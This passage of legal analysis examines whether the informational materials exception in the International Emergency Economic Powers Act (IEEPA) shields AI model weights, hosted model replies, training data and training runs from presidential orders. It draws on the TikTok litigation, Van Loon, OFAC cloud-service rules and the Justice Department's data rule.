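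The effect test fits the history of the 1988 amendment better, but it is harder to apply because Judge Beetlestone did not say how large an effect has to be. An appeals court that wanted to leave ordinary sanctions intact would probably prefer Judge Nichols's approach. It could also require some evidence of purpose but infer that purpose from an obvious and very large effect, so the wording of official memoranda would matter less.

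Chesney, a scholar of national security law, raised a different objection in *TikTok Wins Round One* (2020). The exception protects imports "from any country" and exports "to any country", but does not mention access to a particular company. He asked whether closing TikTok would restrict the flow of information or only redirect it, if Americans could send the same videos abroad through another app. The government similarly argued on appeal that users could post the same content on other platforms.

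This objection has some force, particularly against a test based on effects. But accepting it would also let the president ban a foreign newspaper whenever readers could find the same stories elsewhere. Nothing in the text suggests that the seizures of books and magazines before 1988 would have been acceptable if other copies had been available.

### Three answers to the fully-created rule

The government also relied on OFAC's fully-created rule, arguing that the exception does not protect most TikTok videos because they do not exist until someone uses the app to make them.

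Judge Nichols at first answered this on the facts. In September, he assumed the rule might deserve deference, but noted that people can film a video with their phone's camera and post it on TikTok later. Such a video is complete before it reaches the app.

Judge Beetlestone had to follow the Third Circuit's decision in *Amirnazmi*, which upheld the rule. She declined to enter a "technical and metaphysical debate" about when a TikTok video comes into existence, and asked what the Third Circuit was trying to achieve. *Amirnazmi* had distinguished custom-made material from mass-produced material, which was protected, and a platform used by hundreds of millions of people was clearly in the second group.

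By December Judge Nichols was willing to reject the rule itself. He wrote that it "parrots rather than interprets" the statute, and an agency gets no deference for repeating what Congress wrote. He also found the rule unreasonable because OFAC treats every restriction on services such as marketing as permissible, whatever its purpose. He accepted that many such restrictions are probably lawful, but a ban on marketing foreign books could be a way of keeping the books out.

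Judge Nichols's complaint that the regulation parrots the statute is not very convincing, because it fits the regulation's first paragraph but not the second, where OFAC added the words "not fully created". His point about purpose is better and doesn't depend on how much deference OFAC receives, but it is fairly limited. He did not hold that the exception always protects unfinished material, so OFAC could still forbid an American to write custom software for a sanctioned company if OFAC's aim was to deny that company a service.

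### Personal communications and "anything of value"

TikTok also relied on the personal communications exception in section 1702(b)(1), which bars the president from regulating, directly or indirectly, any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not involve "a transfer of anything of value". Unlike the informational materials exception, it does not require an import or export, so it can protect a message between two people in the same town.

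The government argued that communications on TikTok do transfer something of value, because they benefit the company. Judge Nichols thought this reading would leave the exception covering almost nothing. The phrase about value applies to everything in the list, including letters and telephone calls, which Congress protected even though people have always paid someone to carry them. He concluded that the value has to pass between the people communicating, as part of the communication itself. The exception therefore still applies when an app's owner earns advertising revenue from a conversation between users, but not when one user sends another money through the app.

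He found support in a 1977 committee report, which described the protected messages as private communications "which are not commercial or financial transactions". Some TikTok posts had economic value to their creators, but he accepted that a great many did not.

On appeal, the government argued that TikTok differs from a telephone company, which makes money by carrying messages rather than by licensing or otherwise profiting from their content. Judge Nichols had already called that a difference in degree. The distinction probably doesn't matter much, because the statutory phrase concerns whether a communication involves a transfer of value, not how an intermediary runs its business.

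Chesney's doubt about this part of the ruling is more serious. He pointed out that most people post TikTok videos to reach as many strangers as possible, which makes the videos much more like publications than letters. The judge noted that nobody disputed that the ban would stop personal communications, so he did not need to examine the difference closely. The judge's reasoning is convincing for private messages and comments between friends, but a later court might decide that a video addressed to the public is not personal.

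In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked a similar ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat because its users had raised serious First Amendment questions about losing what was effectively their community's only means of communication. On the record at that stage, the judge did not find that the users were likely to win under the personal communications exception.

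### How much weight the rulings carry

Both TikTok courts issued preliminary injunctions, which preserve the existing situation while a case continues, so neither judge finally decided that the ban was unlawful. In Pennsylvania, the plaintiffs only had to show a chance of success that was "significantly better than negligible, but not necessarily more likely than not". Judge Nichols required a clear showing that TikTok was likely to succeed, so his ruling is somewhat stronger evidence of how he would have finally decided the case.

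These were also trial courts, so other judges may adopt or ignore their reasoning. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that both courts focused on IEEPA's exceptions, although the plaintiffs had also raised constitutional claims. Judge Nichols further based his December injunction on Commerce's failure to consider banning TikTok only if ByteDance failed to sell it. He thought this probably made the decision arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act. That would have been enough for an injunction even if TikTok had lost on both exceptions.

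The injunctions protected more than the exceptions do. The government asked Judge Nichols to limit his order to communications that had no economic value and data that crossed a border. He refused, because sorting TikTok's traffic that way was too detailed a task for a preliminary ruling, and he blocked the prohibitions in full. Videos that one American sent to another therefore also stayed available. In a final judgment, the government would have had a better chance of persuading a court to separate the two kinds of traffic.

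The government appealed in both cases, but the appeals courts never ruled on which test was right. In February 2021, the Biden administration asked to pause the appeals, and in June Biden revoked the orders against both apps, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *TikTok and WeChat National Security Cases Are Dismissed* (2021). The following month, two appeals courts dismissed the TikTok appeals at the Justice Department's request, according to Reuters' *U.S. appeals courts dismiss government's appeals of TikTok rulings* (2021). TikTok then dropped its own lawsuit. When Congress acted against TikTok in 2024, it passed a new statute rather than relying on IEEPA.

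## Are model weights informational materials?

In the TikTok cases, the government did not dispute that videos are informational materials. It would almost certainly dispute that model weights are, because nobody reads, watches or listens to them.

A language model with 70 billion parameters consists mostly of 70 billion numbers, called weights, which the training program has adjusted until the model predicts text well. At two bytes each, a common format, they make a 140-gigabyte file. Someone who opened the file would find a list of numbers that mean nothing individually. A computer can run the model using a much shorter program that specifies how to combine the numbers. The computer converts a user's prompt into numbers, combines these with the weights through many steps of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It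 picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs as "arguably informational materials". The company Legion Legaltech had made that argument in a complaint filed on 23 June 2026 against the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models, but it dropped the suit before any ruling.

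### What the statute's words cover

A developer would start with the words "any information". In ordinary usage, information includes data that only a computer can process. Weights also hold information from training, which is why a model can answer a question about chemistry without looking anything up.

The wording's history also helps the developer. In 1988 Congress exempted a list of items, from publications to tapes, that ended with "or other informational materials". Judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things like those listed. In 1994 Congress moved the general words to the front, widened them to "any information or informational materials", and introduced the examples with "including but not limited to". That order makes it harder to read the examples as a limit.

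Congress also wrote "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and listed compact disks and CD-ROMs. A music CD holds numbers that listeners never see, and it is useless without a machine to turn them into sound. In 1994, CD-ROMs held encyclopedias and databases, but also games and other software. A 140-gigabyte weights file could be stored on about 200 CD-ROMs.

Finished weights should also satisfy OFAC's requirement that materials be fully created, since the file exists before anyone sends it. A developer that agreed to train a new model for a foreign customer, or to adapt an existing one to the customer's needs, would have a much weaker claim to the exception after *Amirnazmi*.

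### Works for people and parts for machines

The government would answer that every item on the list is something people read, look at or listen to, or a medium that carries such things. Courts often interpret a word in light of the words around it, as Judge Willett (2024) did for the Fifth Circuit in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* when he interpreted "property" in IEEPA and in OFAC's regulations. He also wrote that adding "any" to a word "doesn't change that word's meaning". The government lost that case, but it could use the same reasoning to argue that "any information" still means only the kind of information found in books and films.

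It would then describe weights as a machine component. Buyers want a system that writes software or answers customers, and hardly anyone acquires a weights file to learn what the numbers are. The numbers make the system work, much as a loom's settings determine what it weaves.

The developer could reply that nobody buys a music CD for its numbers either. But a CD player reproduces the same recorded performance for every listener, while a model produces new text that depends on what the user asks. Weights therefore resemble a music CD more in how they are stored than in how people use them. A CD-ROM of software is a closer match, but judges don't know whether Congress was thinking of software or only of encyclopedias when it listed CD-ROMs.

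The government would have some trouble arguing consistently that weights are not information. Its lawyers have reason to classify weights as "technology" under export law, and the Harvard Law Review essay considers that classification plausible. But Commerce's regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Officials could argue that "information" has a narrower meaning in IEEPA, but they would still have to explain why the same file counts as information under one set of trade rules and not under the other.

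### The Justice Department's definition

The government states its position most fully in a rule about personal data. In February 2024 President Biden issued an order under IEEPA to restrict sales of Americans' sensitive data, such as genetic, health and location records, to China and other "countries of concern". The Justice Department's regulations under that order took effect in April 2025 (28 C.F.R. Part 202).

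Data brokers could have invoked the informational materials exception, because a database of location records is information in the ordinary sense. The department therefore limited the term to expressive material and excluded data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive" (eCFR). In its example of the fully-created rule, a company agrees to assemble a dataset to a foreign buyer's specifications. The exception does not cover the dataset, because the dataset does not exist when the parties sign.

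The Department of Justice gave its reasons in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the notice that accompanied the final rule. It read the statute's list as showing that Congress wanted to protect expressive works and the media that carry them. It thought the legislative history showed a concern with art, literature, news and the free exchange of ideas. It also argued that a broader definition would let hostile governments use non-expressive data against the United States, which would defeat the purpose of IEEPA.

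One commenter on the draft rule argued that courts would owe the definition no deference after *Loper Bright*. The department replied that section 1704 of IEEPA expressly lets the executive define terms, and that its reading was the best one anyway. Others thought the definition contradicted the Berman Amendment. In response, the department cited the list and the 1994 history, and claimed that Congress had then ratified a meaning narrower than the dictionary's.

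The third objection was that the First Amendment protects even non-expressive data as speech, so the exception must cover it. The department answered that Congress meant "to advance core First Amendment principles, not to wholesale import First Amendment doctrine". As evidence, it cited the fully-created rule. That rule lets the government restrict an unfinished novel, which the First Amendment certainly protects. This answer is fair, but it depends on the disputed claim that Congress approved of the fully-created rule.

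The department made one concession after commenters raised concerns about data that travels with expressive works, such as the location embedded in a digital photograph. The final rule does not restrict such data if it ordinarily accompanies expressive material or is reasonably necessary to transmit it.

The definition applies only to the data rule, so it would not automatically govern an order about AI. But a president who wanted to stop transfers of weights could have an agency copy the definition into new regulations, and its words "technical, functional" would describe a weights file well.

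### Do the statute's words support that limit?

Several of the items that Congress listed can be technical. Publications include engineering handbooks and tables of logarithms, photographs include X-rays, and news wires carry share prices. The department could call a handbook expressive because somebody wrote it for readers. In that case, being "technical" would not exclude much by itself, and exclusion would depend mainly on whether an item is "functional."

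The closing words of the exception are a more serious problem for the department. They exclude certain items that are controlled for export. These controls mostly concern goods, software and technology, so Congress would have had little reason to write the exclusion if the exception had never covered technical material. OFAC seems to have understood the provision this way. Its definition in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, written for one of its sanctions programmes, lists software "that is not publicly available" among the excluded items. It would be odd to specify unpublished software if no software could be informational material.

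This argument isn't conclusive. Some controlled items, such as a manual for building a centrifuge, are both technical and written for readers, so the exclusion would have a purpose even under the department's definition. Legislators also sometimes exclude things out of caution. Still, the argument is better evidence than the legislative history, which contains no reference to computer models.

The department's best argument is that if "any information" included every digital file, the president could not use IEEPA to stop the sale of a stolen customer database or soldiers' medical records. Congress wrote the exception in response to seizures of magazines, and a judge would hesitate to conclude that it had also exempted much of the modern data trade.

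A court might therefore look for a limit between the two positions, such as whether people value the material for what it conveys to them. An engineering handbook would pass that test, while medical records sold in bulk for blackmail would arguably fail it, or at least have little to do with the exchange of ideas. Weights would be a hard case, because people value a model partly for the knowledge it conveys and partly for the work it does.

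The reason for a halt order could affect how a court classified the weights. If officials feared that a model would teach its users to make a biological weapon, they would be treating the weights as a store of dangerous knowledge, which makes them look like information. If officials feared that the model would break into computer systems by itself, they would be treating it as something closer to a machine. Government lawyers would therefore have good reason to emphasise the second danger.

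On the text alone, the developer has the better argument, though not by a wide margin, because the department has to add the word "expressive" to the statute. The developer only needs a court to read "any information" fairly literally, but judges may find that reading too sweeping and adopt a limit that weights don't satisfy.

### Importing published Chinese weights

The strength of the claim also depends on who sends the weights and to whom. The recent debate in Washington has been about imports. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, for anyone to download, modify and run. American officials accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice called distillation, which Moonshot denied doing. One measure they floated was an IEEPA emergency that would restrict commercial transactions involving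 Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). The administration backed off for now after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*.

An American company that downloads Kimi K3 from abroad has the strongest claim to the exception. It is importing a finished file that Moonshot offers to everyone in the same form. The file resembles the mass-produced material that the Third Circuit distinguished from Amirnazmi's custom work, and the public can examine and discuss it. If weights are informational materials, the president could not use IEEPA to forbid the download. *Cernuda* suggests that he also could not forbid the company from running the file afterwards merely because it came from China, since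 the judge in that case protected the exhibition and sale of Cuban paintings already in Miami.

The government might sanction Moonshot instead of banning the model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions "will be on the table" when Chinese firms carry out covert distillation amounting to theft. Under Judge Nichols's test from the TikTok litigation, a court might well uphold a ban on paying Moonshot for technical support or investing in it, because the goal of punishing theft need not concern information. A ban on downloading the free weights would be harder to defend as a measure against the company, because Moonshot isn't paid for downloads.

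In 2025 the White House also discussed an executive order that stopped short of a ban, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A developer would call this indirect regulation under IEEPA, because no company can honestly guarantee that a model contains no hidden flaw, and many would therefore stop using Chinese weights. Judge Beetlestone's effect test would favour that argument, while Judge Nichols would ask whether officials were worried about security or about the content of the models' output to Americans.

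### Publishing American weights and sending them privately

A US developer that publishes its weights exports them to every country, including those under embargo. The file is complete, and the words "whether commercial or otherwise" cover a free release. The exception therefore seems to apply to them as well as it does to Kimi K3, if weights are information at all.

The government would struggle to argue that an order against publishing model weights regulates information only incidentally. With TikTok, it could at least claim that its order was about user data. The purpose of an order against releasing a weights file would be to keep that file from spreading. If the file is information, such an order regulates information directly, and the government could not defend it under either TikTok test.

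Before the release, however, a wholly American developer could also argue that the foreign-interest requirement is not met, because no foreigner has an interest in the file while it sits on the company's servers. The government would answer that foreigners acquire an interest by downloading a copy and accepting the licence. The developer might prefer to win on this point, since a court could accept the argument without deciding what counts as information.

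Of these transfers, private exports of closed weights are the least certain to qualify for the exception. A developer might, for instance, send weights to a foreign partner that will run the model under a confidentiality agreement. The text does not require publication, so a novelist who sends her only manuscript to a publisher in Paris is exporting informational material, even if nobody else has seen it. But the committee that approved the 1988 amendment wanted ideas to circulate, and the developer and its partner have agreed to keep the weights secret. A judge who wanted to limit "any information" could well exclude such transfers.

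Regulators have often treated published material more leniently. The Department of Justice exempted data in open-access repositories from its personal data rule. In January 2025, Commerce issued an export control on model weights, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and not to open ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. These choices make it easier for a court to protect published weights without protecting secret ones, though neither agency was interpreting the exception.

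### Software that nobody owns

Even if weights are not informational materials, an order blocking them would fail if they are not property. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument about a different kind of software in *Van Loon*.

The case was about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions that many computers maintain together. Users deposit cryptocurrency in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, which hides where the money came from. The programs, called smart contracts, run the pools automatically. The developers could at first change the contracts, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the contracts.

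In 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money, and listed its permanent programs among the blocked property. Six users sued, including one who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers.

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users. It held that property must be "capable of being owned", and that ownership requires at least some control over a thing, typically including the right to exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the permanent programs, including the North Koreans, who could still use them after the sanctions.

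OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services, so the government argued that the programs were both. The court rejected this too. A contract needs two parties, and the programs had no operator who could be the second. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, but Judge Willett pointed out that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The programs were not services either, because a service involves human effort. He called them tools that people use in performing one. He distinguished them from programs that someone could still change or disconnect, and he did not decide whether Tornado Cash had an "interest" in any of the programs.

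Published weights resemble those programs in that a developer cannot recall them once thousands of people have copied them, and sanctions will not stop the copies from working. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

But *Van Loon* was decided on ownership, not on difficulty of enforcement. A publisher cannot recall a million paperbacks from their readers, but each reader still owns a copy. Similarly, a company that keeps Kimi K3 on its servers can delete its copy, modify it or lock other people out. That copy is therefore probably property, even though nobody controls all the copies.

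The government would still have to find a foreign interest in a copy that an American company holds. Moonshot might have one through copyright, which the Fifth Circuit treated as a form of property, or through the terms of its licence. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a human author. A licence that required large commercial users to pay Moonshot would give the government a firmer basis than one that let anyone use the model freely.

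*Van Loon* would be most useful against an order blocking every copy of a published model. It would help much less against an order to a particular company about its own copy. It wouldn't help a developer that hasn't published its weights, because that developer can still sell the file, destroy it or keep everyone else from accessing it. Courts outside the Fifth Circuit don't have to follow the decision.

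## Does the exception cover AI services, outputs or training runs?

Most people who use the leading American models have only hosted access, so a ban on transferring weights would not affect them. To cut off foreign users, the president would have to forbid providers from responding to their requests.

Suppose a designer in Toronto pays an American company $20 a month for access to a model hosted in Virginia, and asks it for a two-page history of Canadian poster design. The president then orders the company, under IEEPA, to stop serving foreign users. (Developers in Canada for the startup Legion Legaltech similarly lost access to Fable 5 under export controls in 2026, according to TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.) The designer is a foreign national with a contract, so the government would have little trouble finding a foreign interest, and the company would need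 the exception.

### A prompt from Toronto

The designer writes her prompt in Canada and sends it to Virginia, so it is an import of information. It is also complete before she sends it, which satisfies even OFAC's fully-created rule. The president therefore could not use IEEPA to keep the prompt out, but he wouldn't need to, because he could forbid the company to respond.

The company's chips combine the prompt with the model's weights entirely in Virginia, so nothing crosses a border during the computation. The exception could protect this step only through the word "indirectly", on the theory that barring a company from computing an answer indirectly bars it from exporting that answer.

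The reply then travels to Toronto as ordinary text. If the company had printed the same two pages from an old encyclopedia and mailed them there, it would clearly have exported informational material. The dispute is whether it matters that the model wrote the reply on request.

The designer's payment should have the same status as what she pays for. If the reply is protected, as the Iranian films in *Kalantari* were, an order forbidding the company to charge her card would indirectly restrict the reply. If she is buying a service, the payment has no separate protection.

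Her account looks most like a service. She pays $20 for the right to have the company's machines answer whatever she asks that month, not for a particular document. But the account also stores her old conversations, which are finished text. The government would find it hard to justify stopping her from downloading them, even under OFAC's rule.

The personal communications exception, which covers only messages that transfer nothing of value, probably wouldn't help her much. Unlike a telephone company, the AI company supplies the reply itself, and the designer pays for it. Even if her account were free, a judge might doubt that an exchange with a computer program is "personal" in a provision that lists postal, telegraphic and telephonic communication. If she emails a draft from the model to her brother in Ohio, the exception would cover her email but probably not the drafting service.

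### When does a reply become "fully created"?

The company can argue from the statute's text that the reply is information, that it leaves the United States, and that Congress denied the president power over the export of "any information", whatever the format. The Justice Department's view that the exception covers only expressive material would do little to weaken this argument, since a history of poster design is as expressive as a magazine article. That view would be a bigger obstacle if she had asked for a table of engineering data.

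The government would answer that the designer paid on 1 June and the model wrote the history on 14 June, so the history was not "in existence at the date of the transactions". The company would say that the relevant transaction is the export, and that every word exists before the server sends it. OFAC seems to use the date of the deal, because it lists advance payments for unfinished work among its examples of forbidden transactions.

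The company could try to avoid the problem by charging for each reply after the model has written it. But OFAC also excludes from the exception services that "create, or assist in the creation of" informational materials. A chatbot does this regardless of when the customer pays.

Comparison with a news wire subscription helps the company. Congress named news wire feeds in the statute even though subscribers pay for them in advance, so advance payment alone can't remove material from the exception. The government would point out that a wire agency sends the same report to all its subscribers, while the model generated this history for one customer.

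The government already relies on that distinction. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed for two human rights advocates challenging sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court, quotes a judge's summary of the government's position that the exception covers materials "widely circulated in a standardized format" and not "bespoke" ones. The ACLU found the same narrow reading in at least 12 Treasury regulations. In 2020 the government had applied that reading to training, presentations and amicus briefs supporting the court's prosecutors. If officials consider an amicus brief too bespoke, even though it is a finished document when filed, they would surely say the same of an AI's answer to one person's question.

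No court has endorsed the government's position in these cases, according to Judge Furman (2025) in *Rona v. Trump*. He did not have to decide whether it was correct. The two law professors who brought that case dropped their statutory claim after OFAC wrote the exception into its regulations, and they won a permanent injunction under the First Amendment.

In the advocates' case, the U.S. government's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) accepted that the sanctions do not prohibit "pure independent speech", but distinguished it from services that primarily benefit a sanctioned person. An AI response written for a paying customer looks more like such a service. In September 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, which is ongoing, according to the ACLU's *Smith v. Trump* page.

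A commissioned article resembles a model's reply more closely than a news wire does, because nobody writes it until a buyer asks for it and chooses the subject. OFAC considers such commissions outside the exception but permits many of them by general licence. Its publishing licence, in the eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), allows Americans to commission and pay advances for "identifiable written publications not yet in existence" if the Iranian government is not a party. The licence does not cover customised services such as legal or accounting advice, even if the provider delivers them through informational materials. OFAC might therefore treat a model's draft of a magazine article differently from its answer to a tax question. A licence gives little protection against a halt, because OFAC can withdraw it.

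A search engine, too, creates a page of results in response to one person's request, but the items on the page already exist, like the entries in the searchable database that OFAC exempted in 2003. A model that found and quoted three encyclopedia entries would be doing almost the same thing. But models usually compose new sentences, and officials could call that an alteration of the underlying material. The Justice Department took a similar view in an example for its data rule, reproduced in the eCFR, in which a company that links several existing databases for a fee is substantively altering the data.

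The company's claim is weakest when a user orders custom software. If the designer asks for a program to manage her studio's stock and invoices, the model builds it to her specifications, as a human contractor would. In *Amirnazmi*, the Third Circuit allowed OFAC to regulate that kind of work.

The company could argue that courts should consider the whole product rather than each response. Every subscriber uses the same model, just as every TikTok user had the same app, and Judge Beetlestone placed TikTok on the mass-market side of *Amirnazmi*. But the comparison is weaker for the model's outputs than for the model itself, because millions of people could watch the videos TikTok's users made, while the designer's history may never have a second reader.

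The reply is probably protected under the statute's words alone, but probably not under OFAC's rule. After *Loper Bright* a court could reject the rule, though the part about custom work is the most likely to survive. A judge who wanted a middle course could limit that part to work for customers under sanctions, as in *Amirnazmi*, which would cut off a ministry in Tehran but not the designer in Toronto.

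### How OFAC treats cloud software

OFAC already restricts some hosted software under IEEPA. Its June 2024 *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* banned Americans from supplying technology consulting and design services to anyone in Russia. It also banned support and cloud-based services for business software used to manage companies or to design and manufacture products.

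OFAC's guidance on the ban (2024) defines cloud-based services to include software delivered over the internet. An American company may not sell a Russian firm a subscription to cloud software for planning the firm's operations. It may sell a subscription to electronic health records software, because that software is not one of the listed types, and it may keep offering free public tools such as email and online spreadsheets. The ban also covers indirect supply, so an American company may not provide the banned software to a firm outside Russia that will pass the service on to its Russian parent.

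OFAC repeated in the same guidance that information and informational materials are generally exempt from IEEPA sanctions. It evidently saw no conflict between that exemption and a ban on hosted software, even though planning software returns text and figures to its users. OFAC would presumably classify access to a hosted AI model as a cloud-based service too.

OFAC's Iran rules support the same conclusion. Americans may not export services to Iran without authorisation, but one general licence permits services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". The eCFR text lists messaging, social networking, web browsing, online learning and automated translation, along with cloud services that support them. The licence covers both paid and free services, according to OFAC, but the Iranian government may receive only free, publicly available ones. For Cuba, the commentary *OFAC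 cuba FAQ 785* (2024) notes that OFAC counts remote data storage and virtual machines among the cloud services that support internet communication.

Automated translation is the item most like a chatbot, because a user sends in a text and receives one that did not exist when she asked. OFAC licenses translation, so the agency seems to believe it could otherwise forbid the service. It is less clear whether the licence would also cover a chatbot, because translation helps people communicate with one another, while someone who asks a model for a history of posters isn't necessarily communicating with anybody.

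These licences are limited evidence that the services they cover fall outside the exception. The Iran licence applies to listed transactions "to the extent" that they are not already exempt, so OFAC hasn't formally decided that they all need permission. Agencies also issue licences to reassure nervous companies. A court applying *Loper Bright* would have to decide for itself whether the exception covers hosted access.

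The company could also distinguish the Russian ban by its purpose. OFAC said it wanted to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western computer systems. Planning software mostly returns a company's own data in a more useful form, and the ban was unrelated to what anyone in Russia might read. An order against a general-purpose model might have a very different purpose.

Under Judge Nichols's test from the TikTok litigation, the order's purpose would be critical. If officials feared that the model would teach foreigners to write malicious software, or that a foreign laboratory would distill it, they would be trying to keep information from leaving the country. The government would do better if it wanted to save electricity or stop the model from acting dangerously on its own. Under Judge Beetlestone's effect test, the company would have a strong case whatever the motive, because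 the order would stop every reply to every foreign user.

Both arguments assume that the replies are informational materials. An AI company, unlike TikTok, would have to establish this first. If it failed, it would be selling a service that OFAC may forbid. Judge Willett's remark in *Van Loon* that a service involves human effort probably does not mean that an automatic reply cannot be a service. Engineers keep a hosted model running, and the provider can switch it off, whereas nobody could switch off the programs in that case.

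In some uses of hosted models, the customer reads very little of the output. A Canadian firm might let an AI agent log in to its servers, find a fault and repair it. The agent's commands are text sent across the border, but the firm is paying for a working server. OFAC's Russia guidance lists troubleshooting and software fixes as support services, and a court would have little reason to treat the commands like a news feed.

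A company that relied on the exception would also have to be careful about the word "export", because it would be claiming that something leaves the country. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American hosted software, as Rozenshtein notes, and AI companies would like to keep it that way. The company could hold both positions by saying that it exports the reply while the model stays in the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a similar distinction, observing that a user of Fable never sees the model's weights or source code.

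### Stopping a training run

The exception looks weakest when the president orders a company to stop training. A training run may take place entirely inside one American data centre, with nothing crossing a border. It uses chips, electricity and cooling equipment, none of which is informational material. The weights don't exist in their final form until the run ends, so OFAC would consider them unfinished before then. Even a court that rejected OFAC's rule would have to explain how someone can import or export a model that doesn't yet exist.

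The best contrary argument is that stopping production is an indirect way to stop export. Suppose the president wanted to keep a forthcoming book about American foreign policy from foreign readers. He could seize copies at the port, which the exception plainly forbids, or he could forbid foreign-owned suppliers to sell the printer paper. The ban on paper sales would block the book's export just as well, like cutting off the newspaper's ink in Judge Nichols's example.

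A company could apply this reasoning to training if it had always published its weights and had promised to publish the next set. If officials wrote in a memorandum that they were stopping the training run to keep the new model out of China, their purpose would be to prevent an export. The halt would also prevent that export completely, since a company can't publish weights it never produced. This is probably the strongest case for applying the exception to training.

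The argument still has several weaknesses. The company must first persuade the court that weights are informational materials. It must then overcome the broadest form of the fully-created rule, because OFAC already claims the power to bar Americans from co-producing a film with a partner in an embargoed country. The government would also cite *Walsh*, which left the poster importer's travel unprotected. *Walsh* doesn't settle the matter, because making a thing is more closely connected to exporting it than a trip to Havana is to importing posters. A cautious judge could still rely on it to avoid extending the exception.

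Most training runs would also make a weaker case than this one. If a company plans to keep its weights secret, the government has no export of weights to prevent. The company could say it will eventually send the model's replies to foreign users, but those replies are months away and depend on many later decisions. And if officials fear what the model might do inside the company's own data centre, their purpose is unrelated to foreign trade in information.

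Foreign customers can create a closer case. A Canadian company might rent American chips, train a model on them and download the weights to Toronto. The foreign interest is clear, and a finished file crosses the border. OFAC would say that the company was renting virtual machines, which OFAC treats as a cloud service, and that the file did not exist when the rental began. The company would answer that the government was blocking the rental to keep it from obtaining the file. The company would need evidence of that purpose, because the government could have many other reasons to restrict access to powerful computers.

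A purely domestic developer has less need of the exception, because it can rely on IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement instead.

### Imported training data

There is a much stronger case that the exception covers the data that goes into a training run than that it covers the run itself. If an American company licenses forty years of articles from a French newspaper, it is importing finished publications, which Congress named in the statute. Under *Kalantari* it may pay for them. The president could not use IEEPA to block the purchase, whether the company meant to read the articles or train a model on them.

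*Cernuda* may extend this protection a little further, because it protected the use of Cuban paintings after their import. A developer could argue that training is also a use of imported material, so an order against training on Chinese text, issued for fear that the model would absorb propaganda, would violate the exception. An order against all large training runs would be different because it would apply equally to a company that used only American data, and would affect the French articles only incidentally.

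Data made to a developer's order has less protection, because it doesn't exist when the parties sign the contract and the developer specifies what it wants. Companies often pay people, some of them abroad, to write example answers or rate a model's replies. The Justice Department's data rule already places made-to-order datasets for foreign buyers outside the exception. The rule also limits the exception to expressive material, which would exclude sensor readings and machine logs, though written answers should qualify once they are finished.

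The exception could protect the developer's purchase of the whole French archive without protecting the training run. If the president had validly forbidden the company that owns the chips to rent them out, the developer would have no lawful way to train on the archive.

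## Can the government avoid the exception by using export controls or a new statute?

The last sentence of the informational materials exception excludes some exports. A developer could prove that model weights are informational materials and still lose if its export was among those excluded.

Part of the sentence concerns material "otherwise controlled for export" under sections 5 and 6 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which for decades governed exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Section 5 covered national security controls, and any such control removes the exception's protection. Section 6 covered foreign policy controls, which remove the protection only as far as they promote American policy against terrorism or the spread of weapons. A section 6 control meant to keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon would therefore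 remove it, but one meant to punish a government for jailing journalists would not.

The rest of the sentence concerns acts forbidden by chapter 37 of the federal criminal code, which deals mainly with spying and the disclosure of classified or national defence information. If a contractor trained a model on classified files for the Pentagon, sending the weights abroad could easily break those laws. Exporting a commercial model trained on books and web pages is unlikely to break them.

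The sentence mentions only exports, so it does not weaken an American company's claim to download Kimi K3 from China. The word "otherwise" also implies that the control must come from outside IEEPA. If an IEEPA order counted as an export control for this purpose, the president could remove the protection just by issuing the order that the exception forbids.

### A reference to repealed sections

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which replaced most of the 1979 Act. Congress repealed sections 5 and 6 but left the reference to them in IEEPA. An editors' note on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade law, records the repeal. The note accompanies an arms export statute that also still refers to the two sections. Before the repeal, the editors of the United States Code had moved both sections out of an appendix and renumbered them 4604 and 4605. A table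 by the Office of the Law Revision Counsel (2019) gives the old and new numbers for part of section 6.

A developer would read the sentence literally and argue that nothing can be "controlled for export" under a section that no longer exists. On that reading, the exclusion for export controls now excludes nothing, and the exception protects information whether or not it is export-controlled.

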